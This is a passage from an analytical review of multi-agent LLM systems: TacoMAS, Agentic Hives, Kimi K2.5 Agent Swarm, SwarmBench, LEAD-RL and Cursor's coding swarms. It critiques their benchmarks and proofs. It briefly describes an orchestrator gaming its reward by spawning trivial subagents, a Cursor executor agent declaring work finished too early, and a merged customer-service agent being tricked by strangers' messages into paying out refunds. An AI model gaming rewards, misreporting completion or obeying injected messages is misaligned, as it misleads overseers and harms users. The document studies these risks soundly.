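The run ends when the answer's score reaches a threshold, when the supervising model stops it, or after ten rounds. TacoMAS then returns the latest answer, even if an earlier one scored higher. It also has no rollback, so only a later edit can repair a bad edit.

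Xu and colleagues describe the fast loop with an equation from evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful behaviors spread through a population:

φ_{v,t+1} ∝ φ_{v,t} × exp(η(c_{v,t} − c̄_t)).

Here φ_{v,t} is the influence of agent v, c_{v,t} is its contribution score, c̄_t is the team's average score and η sets the strength of the update. If two agents start with equal influence and score 0.8 and 0.4, then with η = 1 the first has about 1.5 times the other's influence after one round. The software gives every agent written advice rather than storing these weights, and the equation models what the advice is meant to achieve.

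### Five agents and a question about Workday

One finance question is whether the software company Workday reports gross or net retention. Both measure revenue kept from existing customers, but only net retention includes extra sales to them. The answer is in Workday's annual report to US regulators (the 10-K), but the initial team kept citing secondary sources.

| Update | Diagnosis | Agent removed | Agent added | Link edit |
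|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieval is the bottleneck and the calculator is irrelevant | Calculator | Researcher | Changes the type of the searcher–verifier link |
| 2 | The searcher is stuck and evidence isn't reaching the verifier | Searcher | Second researcher | Adds researcher to verifier |
| 3 | The researchers cite secondary sources | Second researcher | Searcher for primary filings | Adds planner to reflector |
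| 4 | Retrieval has to be stricter | Searcher for primary filings | Searcher for 10-K and 10-Q (quarterly) reports | None |

After the fourth update the team found the passage in the annual report and the verifier accepted the answer.

The supervising model diagnosed much the same fault each time and made the replacement more specialized. This may not have required new agents, since the fast loop could have added one sentence to the original searcher's prompt telling it to use only company filings. A replacement may benefit from starting without a long history of unhelpful sources, but in this case we can't separate that benefit from the benefit of better instructions.

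An easier question, on how far the chipmaker Micron beat or missed its forecast gross margin, needed only one update. The supervising model replaced the calculator with a researcher that extracts figures from filings. The team then found both margins and subtracted one from the other without a calculator.

### Small updates can replace most of the team

The limits on each update prevent a sudden reorganization, but they don't limit how much the team can change over a run. In a ten-round run with K = 2, updates can follow rounds 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The last comes too late to affect the answer, which leaves four updates with up to two replacements each. The sink has to stay, but two updates are enough to replace the other four original agents. By round 5, the sink may be the only original member left.

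The links can change almost as completely. Five agents have 20 possible one-way links between them, and four updates can make 16 link edits.

Xu and colleagues found that the number of agents stayed fairly stable while the number of links grew, and concluded that the slow loop mainly rewires existing agents. But the number of agents is a poor measure of whether the team kept the same agents, because replacing one doesn't change the total. In the Workday case, the team had five members throughout, despite four replacements.

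A new agent also has little time to show whether it is useful. The second researcher worked for only two rounds and had the judge's feedback for just one of them. A larger K would give new agents more time but leave fewer chances to change the team before round ten.

Other systems limit restructuring over the whole run. *MANTA* (2026) lets its controller revise the topology once, within set bounds, after an auditor finds a fault in how the agents work together. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) imposes a waiting time that starts at five minutes and doubles after each consecutive rollback, up to an hour. TacoMAS could adopt a similar rule or cap the total number of replacements per run.

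### Results on four benchmarks

Xu and colleagues compared TacoMAS with 20 baselines, most of them multi-agent systems.

| Benchmark | Task | TacoMAS | Best baseline | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research in company filings | 0.767 | Single agent, 0.539 | 22.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts in a large document collection | 0.745 | SelfOrg, 0.688 | 5.7 |
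| PlanCraft | Planning how to craft items in Minecraft | 0.887 | SwarmAgentic, 0.812 | 7.5 |
| WorkBench | Office tasks using email, calendars and other tools | 0.824 | SwarmAgentic, 0.651 | 17.3 |

SelfOrg rebuilds the links between its agents every round, while SwarmAgentic designs a team for each question and then keeps it fixed. Averaged across the four benchmarks, TacoMAS scores 13.3 points higher than the best baseline for each one. Its average lead over any single baseline is larger. SwarmAgentic, the strongest baseline overall, averaged 0.593, compared with 0.806 for TacoMAS.

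Two of the test sets are small. The finance set has only 50 questions, so the lead there is about 11 questions. BrowseComp-Plus has 100, and a lead of about six questions could easily be due to chance.

The benchmarks and five of the baselines (a single agent and four kinds of fixed team) come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). However, the two papers report opposite results on when teams help. In Kim and colleagues' results, averaged over nine models, a team with a central orchestrator scored 0.631 on finance, compared with 0.349 for a single agent, while every kind of team did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft. In the TacoMAS experiments, the single agent beat all four fixed teams on finance, and all four beat the single agent on PlanCraft. These baseline results therefore depend heavily on the setup, and differences in models and scoring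 may explain the reversal.

The finance score is also hard to compare with published results. Xu and colleagues give an answer partial credit for each item it gets right on a grading checklist, while *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) combines the items into a single verdict of right or wrong. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, the best single model in May 2026 scored 64.4% on 337 private questions. TacoMAS's 76.7% doesn't show that a team of small models has overtaken that model.

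### Changing the team too often, or never

On the finance questions, Xu and colleagues also varied how often the team could change. Frequent updates made runs unstable, while a permanently fixed team kept agents from specializing fully. The default schedule did best. This supports separating fast and slow changes, although a test on 50 questions can't determine the best interval.

The team's starting size also mattered. Small teams lacked some useful roles, while large ones were harder to coordinate and less affected by the capped number of edits.

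In many runs, the slow loop never changed the team. The median number of team updates was zero for both kinds of PlanCraft task and for five of WorkBench's seven categories. Runs without an update normally ended within two rounds, because the first update is due after round 2. TacoMAS scored 0.887 on PlanCraft, compared with 0.560 for a fixed centralized team, but it kept the same team in at least half of the tasks. So much of that gap probably comes from the written feedback and the chance to try again.

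Harder questions in the other two benchmarks led to more restructuring. On BrowseComp-Plus, the median number of updates rose from zero for short answers to four for the longest. Finance questions that take an expert at most five minutes had a median of one update and a score of 0.914, while those that take at least ten minutes had a median of ten updates and a score of 0.651.

A median of ten is odd, because ten rounds with K = 2 allow only five updates. This may be because the supervising model can request another update immediately, an option that appears in its prompt but not in the main algorithm. If so, the team changed about as often as its members adapted on the questions that involved the most restructuring.

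### A stronger supervisor and a judge that may have the answers

The agents in TacoMAS ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro supervised them. The baselines also ran on Flash-Lite, and Xu and colleagues don't report giving any of them a Pro supervisor. Some of TacoMAS's lead may therefore come from Pro's advice, which could help a fixed team just as much.

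The TacoMAS paper tried several supervising models, and accuracy rose during the run with each. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on Pro alone, but the comparison is only with TacoMAS's own starting point. A fairer test would give a fixed team the same feedback from Pro and also have Pro answer the questions by itself. SelfOrg stopped improving as it made more model calls, while TacoMAS continued to improve, but the paper didn't test the other baselines this way.

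It is also unclear whether the judge received the grading checklist when it scored answers during the run. The main algorithm gives it only the question and the answer. But the appendix, which is supposed to list every prompt, has only one prompt for scoring a complete answer, and that prompt includes the checklist. In the finance benchmark, Bigeard and colleagues derived these checklists from experts' answers, so a judge given one effectively has the answer key.

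Xu and colleagues call the stopping behavior an "unsupervised" signal of difficulty, which suggests that the judge did not use the checklist during the run, but they never say so directly. If the judge did use it, repeated attempts alone could raise the success rate considerably. For example, the fixed centralized team solved 56% of PlanCraft tasks on its first attempt. With two independent attempts and a judge that always recognizes a correct answer, it would solve 1 − 0.44² = 81%, without any advice or change of team. A team that succeeds 20% of the time would reach 89% after ten attempts. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but the baselines would still need the same judge for a fair comparison.

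Rerunning the benchmarks with a judge that sees only the question and the answer would settle the matter. *MANTA* avoids this problem at the design stage, because its auditor looks for faults in the collaboration and doesn't judge whether the answer is correct.

### What the convergence theorem proves

Xu and colleagues say that changing the team more slowly than its members "follows from evolutionary game theory", but an older result from that field supports the opposite order. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, simulated 1,000 players who could either cooperate with or exploit their neighbors. With about 30 ties per player, cooperation won completely only when ties changed roughly four times as fast as strategies, because cooperators then escaped exploitative neighbors quickly. This doesn't refute TacoMAS, since agents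 that share a goal face a different problem, but it does show that the right order depends on the situation. For example, if a searcher keeps passing on false figures, cutting its link at once may be better than waiting.

The theorem in *TacoMAS* is supposed to show that the two loops together bring the team close to a stable, well-performing arrangement. It measures how far away the team is with

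L = d(T, A) + η(f̄*(T) − f̄(π, T)).

The distance d counts the agents and links that would have to change to reach the nearest team in a target set A. The other term compares the best average contribution possible with the present team, f̄*, with the one its members achieve now, f̄, where π describes how influence is divided among them. If p is the chance that an edit helps, the theorem states that

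E[L_{t+1}] ≤ (1 − γ)L_t + ε̃, with γ = 2p − 1.

With p = 0.6, the expected value of L would shrink by a fifth at each step, apart from the error term ε̃.

The result assumes that p is above one half, which Xu and colleagues do not test. They check a different assumption, about the fast loop, and find that the average contribution score tended to rise between rounds, although the chance of a rise in any particular round was close to one half. Comparing forked copies of the team, as with AgentDynEx's nudges, would test the edits themselves.

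Even if p is high enough, the proof doesn't work as written. Under the assumption, an edit is helpful if it raises the best score the team could achieve, but the proof requires an edit that reduces the distance d. An edit can raise that score and still increase d. Suppose the ideal team has one searcher for company filings and the current team has one web searcher instead. Adding a second web searcher might raise the achievable score from 0.50 to 0.55, but it would also increase d, because the ideal team has no web searchers.

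A more basic problem is that the target set A includes every topology. A team belongs to A if its members are doing as well as they can, at least locally, with their present topology. Every topology has some state like this, even one with no searcher. The distance d is therefore always zero, and no edit can reduce it. Restricting A to the best topologies would make d meaningful, but the proof would then need a new assumption that edits usually reduce d.

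The error term is also large. It can be as large as the number of edits in an update, which is at least six with the default limits. At p = 0.6, an error of six would let the expected distance settle at 6 / 0.2 = 30 agents and links, more than a team of five contains. The argument also requires K to be large enough for the agents to settle between updates, but the experiments use K = 2. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a good final team, and the support for TacoMAS comes from its benchmark results.

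### Agentic Hives: when the number of agents settles

In *Agentic Hives*, Garnier (2026) uses economic theory to ask whether a changing population of agents ever stabilizes. He groups agents into families, such as perception, reasoning and generation, which compete for computing resources much as industries compete for capital and labor. His model also has a fast and a slow process. An orchestrator immediately finds the best division of resources for any given population, and the population then changes gradually.

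The output of family j is

Y_j = A_j × F_j(K_j) × (N_j)^{η_j} × Π_{k≠j} (N_k)^{γ_jk}.

A_j is the productivity of family j, F_j(K_j) is what it gets out of its resources, and N_j is its number of agents. The exponent η_j shows how much additional agents help. With η_j = 0.7, doubling the number of agents raises the family's output by 62% if its resources stay the same. The exponent γ_jk is the effect of family k on family j, positive if k helps j and negative if k hinders it.

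The population of each family follows

dN_j/dt = V_j × N_j,

where V_j is the value of one more agent minus its cost. A family grows while another agent is worth more than it costs and shrinks when the reverse is true. At equilibrium V_j is zero for every active family.

Garnier derives different outcomes from the two exponents:

- The population settles at a single equilibrium if every η is below 1 and the families affect each other only weakly. For each family, the absolute values of its γ terms must add up to less than (1 − η_max) / (1 + ση_max), where σ measures how quickly additional output loses value. With η = 0.7 and σ = 1, the limit is about 0.18.
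- Several equilibria can exist if two families help each other and at least one has an η of 1 or more. The starting population then determines which equilibrium the system reaches. In one example, a system that starts with five agents in each of three families ends up with mostly perception and reasoning agents, while another starting point leads to more generation agents.
- Cycles can occur when one family helps another that gets in its way. For example, many reasoning agents make perception agents more useful, so perception grows. If perception agents then crowd out reasoning, reasoning shrinks, perception loses its support and shrinks too, and reasoning recovers.

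To steer such a system, Garnier suggests isolating families from each other, which weakens the γ terms, or capping their size.

The numerical examples don't follow from the model, however. They all set σ = 1, which means that the value of output is its logarithm. A logarithm depends on proportional gains, and help from another family multiplies output without changing the proportional gain from one more agent. Garnier's own formula for V_j then reduces to

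V_j = w_j × η_j / N_j − c_j,

where w_j is the weight given to the family's output and c_j is the cost of an agent. The γ terms have disappeared. Each family therefore has exactly one equilibrium, w_jη_j / c_j, and approaches it steadily whatever the other families do. For the perception family in the basic example, this gives 0.35 × 0.7 / 1 = 0.245 agents, while the paper reports 4.2. Neither the example with two equilibria nor the one with cycles can arise under this formula.

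The theory of cycles has another problem. Garnier defines V_j as the rate at which total welfare rises when family j grows, and uses this definition to prove that welfare never falls as the population changes. But a population that completes a cycle returns to its starting welfare, so welfare can't have risen along the way. His explicit formula for V_j leaves out family j's effect on the other families' output, so it generally isn't the rate he defines. Cycles might still occur under that formula with a different value of σ, but welfare could then fall during part of the cycle.

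Garnier presents the work as purely theoretical and notes that treating the number of agents as continuous may be inaccurate for small populations. This caveat clearly applies to a team of five like the one in TacoMAS, which can only add or remove whole agents. The exponents are still worth measuring in larger systems. An operator could add searchers one at a time to see whether each helps less than the last, and check whether more searchers make the verifiers more useful or overload them.

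## Kimi Agent Swarm: training a model to decide when to create agents

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model, Kimi K2.5, to decide when to create subagents, how many to create and what to ask them to do. It released the model in early 2026 and calls this way of working Agent Swarm. Dang and colleagues also trained their orchestrator, but to choose among existing agents. By contrast, AgentSpawn creates a helper when a weighted score passes a threshold, and TacoMAS gives a supervising model written guidelines for changing the team.

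### What a new subagent receives

According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the orchestrator has two tools for creating subagents. One defines a subagent by giving it a name and a system prompt, the standing instructions that describe its role. The other launches it on a task, and the orchestrator can launch several subagents at once. Each subagent works in its own context and returns a single message.

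This is a spawn, because the subagent gets instructions and a task but not the orchestrator's conversation. Subagents can search the web and use a browser. The tool that defines them has no field for tools or permissions, so the orchestrator cannot directly give one subagent narrower access than another.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a web page about 32 video game recordings totaling around 40 GB. The orchestrator created 32 subagents, one for each recording. Each subagent extracted frames, noted the main events and saved its analysis to a file, and the orchestrator built the page from these files. However, the model already had instructions, in a file, to use parallel subagents for large videos, so this example does not show a learned decision to create them.

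### Rewarding results, helpers and finished subtasks

Moonshot trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training makes the behavior that earned a high reward more likely. The subagents ran on frozen earlier versions of the model, which training did not change. Whether the team's answer is right doesn't show how well each subagent did. By training only the orchestrator, Moonshot avoided having to divide the credit among the agents. Training began with small subagents, to save computation, and later moved to larger ones.

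The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first term, r_parallel, rewards creating subagents, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks the subagents complete. The last term, r_perf, scores the result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

The reward for creating subagents addresses what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. Suppose that early in training the orchestrator gets 50% of questions right alone but only 40% with subagents, because it hasn't yet learned to brief them. If the reward depended only on results, the orchestrator would stop creating subagents before it learned to use them. If a correct answer earns 1 and using subagents earns an extra 0.2, the average reward is 0.6 with subagents and 0.5 without, so the orchestrator keeps practicing with them. Once λ₁ reaches zero, creating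 subagents increases the reward only if they improve the result or help the orchestrator finish within its limits.

But an orchestrator can also collect this bonus by creating dozens of subagents with pointless jobs, which the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism. The r_finish term makes this less rewarding, since subagents won't finish tasks that are impossible or badly defined. The orchestrator could still earn both bonuses with trivial jobs, such as looking up today's date, which a subagent will finish every time. This is another reason why reducing the two weights to zero matters.

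The training tasks also encouraged parallel work without explicit instructions to do it. Many required searching numerous independent sources, reading long documents or downloading large sets of files, which a single agent could not have finished within its step limit. Accuracy and the number of subagents working in parallel rose together during training.

### Critical steps

The limit on each run counts critical steps, which approximate how long the user has to wait. The run consists of stages. In each stage t, the orchestrator takes S_main steps, usually one, and may start a group of subagents that work at the same time. The stage lasts until the slowest of them has finished:

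CriticalSteps = Σ_t (S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t))

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and launches four subagents, which need 10, 12, 30 and 8 steps. The total is 1 + 10 + 12 + 30 + 8 = 61 steps, but only 1 + 30 = 31 of them are critical. With a limit of 40 critical steps, this run would finish, while a single agent that needed 60 steps for the same work would not.

Only the longest job affects the number of critical steps. Halving the 12-step job would leave the number at 31, but splitting the 30-step job into two independent 15-step jobs would reduce it to 16. This gives the orchestrator an incentive to divide work evenly, even after the bonus for creating subagents has disappeared.

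The measure is less effective against waste. A fifth subagent that spent 25 steps repeating the others' work would raise the total from 61 to 86 but leave the critical steps at 31. The user would wait the same amount of time but pay for the extra work. Judging a swarm therefore also requires its total steps or tokens.

### Gains in accuracy and time

The Kimi Team tested the swarm on two public benchmarks and one of its own.

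| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Swarm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 60.6% | 78.4% | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | Filling in large tables from many sources | 72.7% | 79.0% | 6.3 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | Mass downloads, reading over 100 documents, writing very long texts | 41.6% | 58.3% | 16.7 |

The swarm's largest gain, 17.8 points on BrowseComp, came against a single agent that failed a question if it filled its context window of 256,000 tokens. The Kimi Team also tested a single agent that could discard its history and continue. This crude method raised the single agent's score by 14.3 points to 74.9%, leaving the swarm 3.5 points ahead. As with Quine's restarts, much of the benefit came from starting with an empty context, which doesn't require a second agent.

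The gain on the in-house benchmark is also hard to generalize, because its designers chose tasks that benefit from dividing the work. Part of the swarm's improvement may come from extra computation. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, but each subagent could take up to 100, and the Kimi Team doesn't report how many tokens the swarm used in total.

The evidence on speed is stronger. On WideSearch, the researchers measured how long the swarm and a single agent took to reach scores from 30% to 70%. The swarm was three times as fast at the lowest target and 4.5 times as fast at the highest. The single agent's time roughly quadrupled between the two, while the swarm's rose much less in absolute terms. Kimi's launch post says runtime fell by 80% in internal tests, which is close to the 4.5-fold speedup.

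The post gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls for K2.5, an average of 15 calls per subagent if a run reaches both limits. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) gives limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6. The average falls to about 13, so K2.6 can divide work among more agents but doesn't allow more work for each. These are the company's stated limits, and they don't show that 300 agents do better than 100.

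Zhang's survey divides orchestration into five decisions: when to create an agent, whom to give a task, how agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. None of the 84 works in its collection, which runs to May 2026, explicitly used reinforcement learning to train the decision of when to stop. Kimi's reward encourages the orchestrator to start useful work but doesn't specifically train it to stop a subagent whose result is no longer needed.

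### More parallel agents need not save more time

In *SwarmBench* (August 2026), Gao, Jin and colleagues compared ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems in eight kinds of task, from mathematics to finding the cause of a software failure. The orchestrators could not use the task's tools or answer on their own, so they had to create subagents and choose a role, tools and one of six smaller models for each.

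The researchers measured the average number of subagents running at once, counting only the time when at least one was active. They also calculated a "parallelism gain", the combined duration of all model and tool calls divided by the actual duration of the run. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but its parallelism gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate number of subagents.

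Time that the orchestrator spends working alone can explain such a gap. If four subagents work in parallel for ten minutes and the orchestrator then spends ten minutes combining their reports, four subagents are running whenever any are active. But the system has done 50 minutes of work in 20 minutes, which is only 2.5 times faster. Another language model rated the orchestrators on dividing tasks, delegating them and combining the results, and combining was the weakest skill overall.

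Even the gain can overstate how much time a swarm saves, because it compares the run with doing the same work one call at a time. If two subagents each spend ten minutes on the same search, the gain is 2, although one agent would have finished just as quickly. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own measure of speedup, and reports that measure together with accuracy, critical steps and tokens.

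Kimi K2.5 came ninth out of ten in average accuracy, at 32.8%, while GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5%. Training a model to run swarms therefore didn't make it a good orchestrator in an unfamiliar system. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Kimi normally works with subagents based on its own model and can run searches itself. The benchmark also can't show whether a model can correctly decide to create no helpers, because the rules always require them.

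To check whether swarms do better simply because they cost more, Gao and colleagues gave a single agent the same budget and let it keep revising its answer. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the orchestrator and the single agent, the swarm did better on three of four tasks: understanding many documents, writing long texts and searching widely. On the fourth, finding the cause of a failure, the swarm scored 2%, which is too low to support a conclusion. The swarm's subagents could use five models besides Haiku, so some of its advantage may come from the choice of models. The single agent also kept revising within one line of work rather than starting again with a clean context.

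Another comparison separates the benefit of creating subagents from the benefit of running them in parallel. The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to lead AOrchestra, a system that creates subagents but runs them one after another. On the wide search task, AOrchestra scored 38.6% and the parallel swarm scored 38.7%, so working in parallel brought no gain in accuracy there, though it can save time. The swarm was clearly better at understanding many documents (48.8% against 36.0%).

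Orchestrators can improve without further training. Gao and colleagues had a language model turn records of earlier runs into three kinds of notes: workflows for each kind of task, practical tips, and profiles of the models available as subagents. Adding the notes to GPT-5.4's context raised its scores on four tasks by 0.3 to 6.5 points. Leaving out the profiles lowered scores the most, so knowing what a subagent can do was at least as useful as knowing how to organize the work. However, the earlier runs came from SwarmBench itself, and notes from other tasks made Claude Haiku 4.5 worse at wide search.

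### Whether to train the subagents too

Wu and colleagues tested the same models on BrowseComp with and without a swarm, under the same budget. "Speedup" in the table is total steps divided by critical steps. In the earlier example, it would be 61 / 31, or about 2.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with swarm | Change in points | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% | +9.1 | 1.67 |
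| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% | +7.9 | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 71.2% | +6.0 | 1.44 |
| Ling-3-Flash | 59.0% | 58.0% | −1.0 | 1.69 |
| Ling-3-Flash after the researchers' training | 66.5% | 73.5% | +7.0 | 1.71 |

In the fourth row, parallel work did not improve the answers. Before training, Ling-3-Flash ran its subagents in parallel about as much as it did afterward, but its answers were no better than when it worked alone. The speedup was almost the same before and after training, so it could not have shown whether the subagents improved the answers.

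The model first learned to imitate example runs, then trained with reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues compared three versions of the reinforcement learning stage. All three started from the same imitation-trained model and rewarded only a correct final answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
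| Then orchestrator only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Then both, with shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Then both, with credit filtered by report | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Training only the orchestrator, as Moonshot did, left the model less accurate than before. Wu and colleagues suggest this happened because the orchestrator trains with frozen subagents, but the updated model is then used for both roles, so the orchestrator has to work with subagents unlike those it trained with. This could also affect Kimi, whose subagents run on K2.5. But the experiment used a smaller model and didn't include Moonshot's temporary bonuses for creating subagents and finishing subtasks.

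Training both roles creates the credit problem that Moonshot avoided by freezing the subagents. In the method that did best, called LEAD-RL, a separate model labels each subagent's report helpful, neutral or harmful during training. This model is given the correct answer but not told whether the team got it right. The method then uses the label to adjust A, the credit the subagent would receive from the team's result. A helpful report gets max(A, 0), a harmful one gets min(A, 0), and a neutral one gets A unchanged.

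Suppose one subagent correctly rules out a candidate, but the orchestrator ignores it and answers wrongly, so that A is −1. Training with shared credit would discourage the subagent's good work, so the filter sets its credit to 0, while the orchestrator still receives −1. A subagent that invents a source is not rewarded if the team happens to answer correctly.

The improvement in efficiency is more convincing than the improvement in accuracy. Critical steps fell by 39% compared with the imitation-trained model, although the reward did not include steps or tokens. Accuracy rose by only one point, which could be chance. Most of the 15.5 points that Ling-3-Flash gained as an orchestrator came from imitating good runs. Even with the best version, fewer than a third of reports were helpful and one in ten were harmful, so much of the delegated work still did nothing for the answer.

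### How dependencies limit the gain

Some steps have to wait for others, however well an orchestrator divides the work. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps, each of which can begin only when all its prerequisites are complete. If the task contains W units of work and its longest chain of dependent steps takes L, n equally fast agents need at least W/n or L, whichever is larger, to finish it.

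Suppose a market report requires 12 independent lookups and then three writing steps that must be done in order, and every step takes a minute. One agent needs 15 minutes. Four agents can do the lookups in three minutes and finish the report in six, and twelve agents can finish it in four. A thirteenth agent would not make it faster, because the longest chain of dependent steps, one lookup followed by three writing steps, takes four minutes. If each lookup depended on the previous one, the report would take 15 minutes with any number of agents.

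Critical steps measure the length of the critical path in a particular run. The task's own dependencies set a minimum for that length. A long path may therefore mean that the orchestrator divided the work badly or that the task could not be divided further.

Chai bases his simulated tasks on records of two real searches for better ways to train models, one for a language model and one for an image generator. A typical task has 723 steps in 17 layers, and steps take up to ten times as long in the deepest layer as at the start. All the steps together take roughly 3,000 units of time, and a chain through all 17 layers takes about 94. Even with no time lost to coordination, an unlimited number of agents could therefore finish only about 32 times as fast as one agent.

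The gain also depends on what the user wants. Chai scores a swarm either by the share of steps it completes or by the best result it finds. Extra agents can raise the share of steps completed by working through more of the side branches. But in the language model search, the best recipe was 94% of the way down the network, so reaching it meant working through nearly the whole chain. Extra agents can't shorten that chain, although they can make it more likely that at least one branch leads to a good result. Two searches are too few to predict much about other kinds of work, such as customer service.

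Dependencies between steps may help explain why Kim and colleagues found that a team with a central orchestrator helped on finance questions but not in PlanCraft. Agents can look up financial figures independently, whereas in PlanCraft an agent may need each crafted item to make the next. But the TacoMAS experiments showed the opposite pattern, so a task's structure alone doesn't predict the result.

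### Folding subagents into one agent

Many companies have created more subagents than they need. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* advised them to merge some of these back into the main agent. In several business deployments, a single agent with "skills" (instructions it loads only when needed) often did better than a team of subagents, and often at lower cost and with less delay. It also often did better than a single agent with every instruction in one long prompt.

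Systems usually end up with too many subagents because each department builds its own, and the system comes to resemble the company's organization chart. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the article, describes some of the consequences. Details are lost at each handover, departments build overlapping agents, and their rules accumulate in a shared prompt until they contradict each other. Departments test only their own parts, so nobody tests the whole system.

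Suppose an online shop has separate subagents for deliveries and refunds, and a customer wants a refund for one item in a late parcel. The orchestrator has to summarize the complaint for both subagents and reconcile their replies. A single agent can read the whole complaint and load the instructions for deliveries and then refunds, without a handover. Replacing the two subagents with one agent isn't a merge in the sense used so far, because developers make the change between runs and there aren't two sets of memories to combine.

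Anthropic recommends keeping subagents in three situations:

- a single agent's performance measurably declines as its context fills up;
- several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that nobody needs afterward;
- a single agent has trouble choosing among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier advice that programmers use subagents for side tasks. Such a subagent is no longer needed once it returns its result, whereas a permanent refunds agent adds a handover to every conversation about refunds.

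The evidence for folding comes from Anthropic's customers, whom the article doesn't name. One found its new system about twice as fast as the old one, according to Cornelißen. Companies that asked for help probably had more trouble with subagents than most, so these results don't show how often a typical system would benefit. Improved models may also be part of the explanation. Anthropic found that many proposed designs included classifiers, fixed reasoning steps and separate branches for work that the model could now do without them.

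Anthropic supplies a migration kit that guides developers through finding such patterns, evaluating alternatives and verifying the new design. The safest approach is to remove one subagent at a time and compare the outcome, cost and delay of the same complete conversations before and after. If the shop removed both subagents at once, faster deliveries might hide a rise in wrongly refused refunds. Testing only the refund step could miss errors that come from the handover.

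Such a test can still miss a change in permissions. Anthropic lists separate permissions as a strength of subagents. If only the refunds subagent could pay out money, merging it into an agent that reads messages from strangers lets that agent pay out money too. The ordinary test conversations would probably go as well as before, so the shop would also have to test messages written to trick the agent into paying, or keep human approval for refunds.

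## Cursor's coding swarms: conflicts and duplicated work among hundreds of agents

Kimi's subagents mostly gather information and report back, so they rarely interfere with each other. Agents that write one program together all change the same code, and any of them can break or undo another's work. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, repeatedly had this problem when it tried to run hundreds of agents on one project. Its engineer Wilson Lin described the attempts in three posts in 2026.

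### From a shared file to a tree of planners

Cursor's first design gave all agents equal status. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file before writing to it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. In January, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or wrote to the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

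Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but no agent was responsible for the project as a whole. The agents made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts.

Cursor next gave its agents different roles, as Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A planner wrote the plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. Each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan could not adapt to problems discovered along the way. Cursor therefore dropped the planner and the judge and gave their jobs to the executor, which now had to plan, research, create workers, review code, merge it and decide when to stop. The executor began pausing at random, doing the work itself and declaring the project finished too early.

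Cursor had also added an integrator, an agent that checked and combined all the workers' changes. With hundreds of workers and only one integrator, changes piled up, so Cursor removed the integrator.

Sharing files can work in other settings. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents without assigned roles shared a directory while working on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A communicating team solved as many tasks as a group of independent agents four times its size. These agents used the directory to pass on discoveries, which several agents could read at once and still find useful. Cursor's agents had to wait for one another because they used their file to divide up one project. Park and colleagues also found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or progress has no clear measure.

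### How the tree of agents grows

Cursor settled on a design with only planners and workers. A root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. If it decides that part of the work can stand alone, it creates a subplanner for that part, which can create its own subplanners. Planners also create tasks for workers. Each worker edits its own copy of the code and sends the planner that requested the task one report on what it did and any concerns or surprises. The planner can then create more tasks, even if it had considered its part finished.

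Suppose the task is to build a database. The root planner might create subplanners for reading queries, running them and storing data. If storage turns out to be complicated, its subplanner can create another subplanner for crash recovery, while the one for reading queries may need only a few workers. The tree grows deeper where the work is harder, and nobody has to choose the number of agents in advance.

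A planner decides when to create agents, as Kimi's orchestrator does, but Cursor shaped that judgement with prompts instead of training. Planners created only a few tasks when asked to "generate many tasks", but planned much more ambitiously when asked for 20 to 100. Lin suspects that the swarm scales mainly because each agent's context stays small, and less because agents work in parallel. Kimi's BrowseComp results support the importance of a fresh context, but Cursor did not test the two effects separately.

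An early version of this swarm spent about a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. At its peak, it made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes to the code) an hour. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune. The swarm kept going partly because Cursor tolerated small errors. When every commit had to be perfect, one mistake could stop the whole system because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin recommends a final pass to clean up a snapshot of the code before release.

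### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

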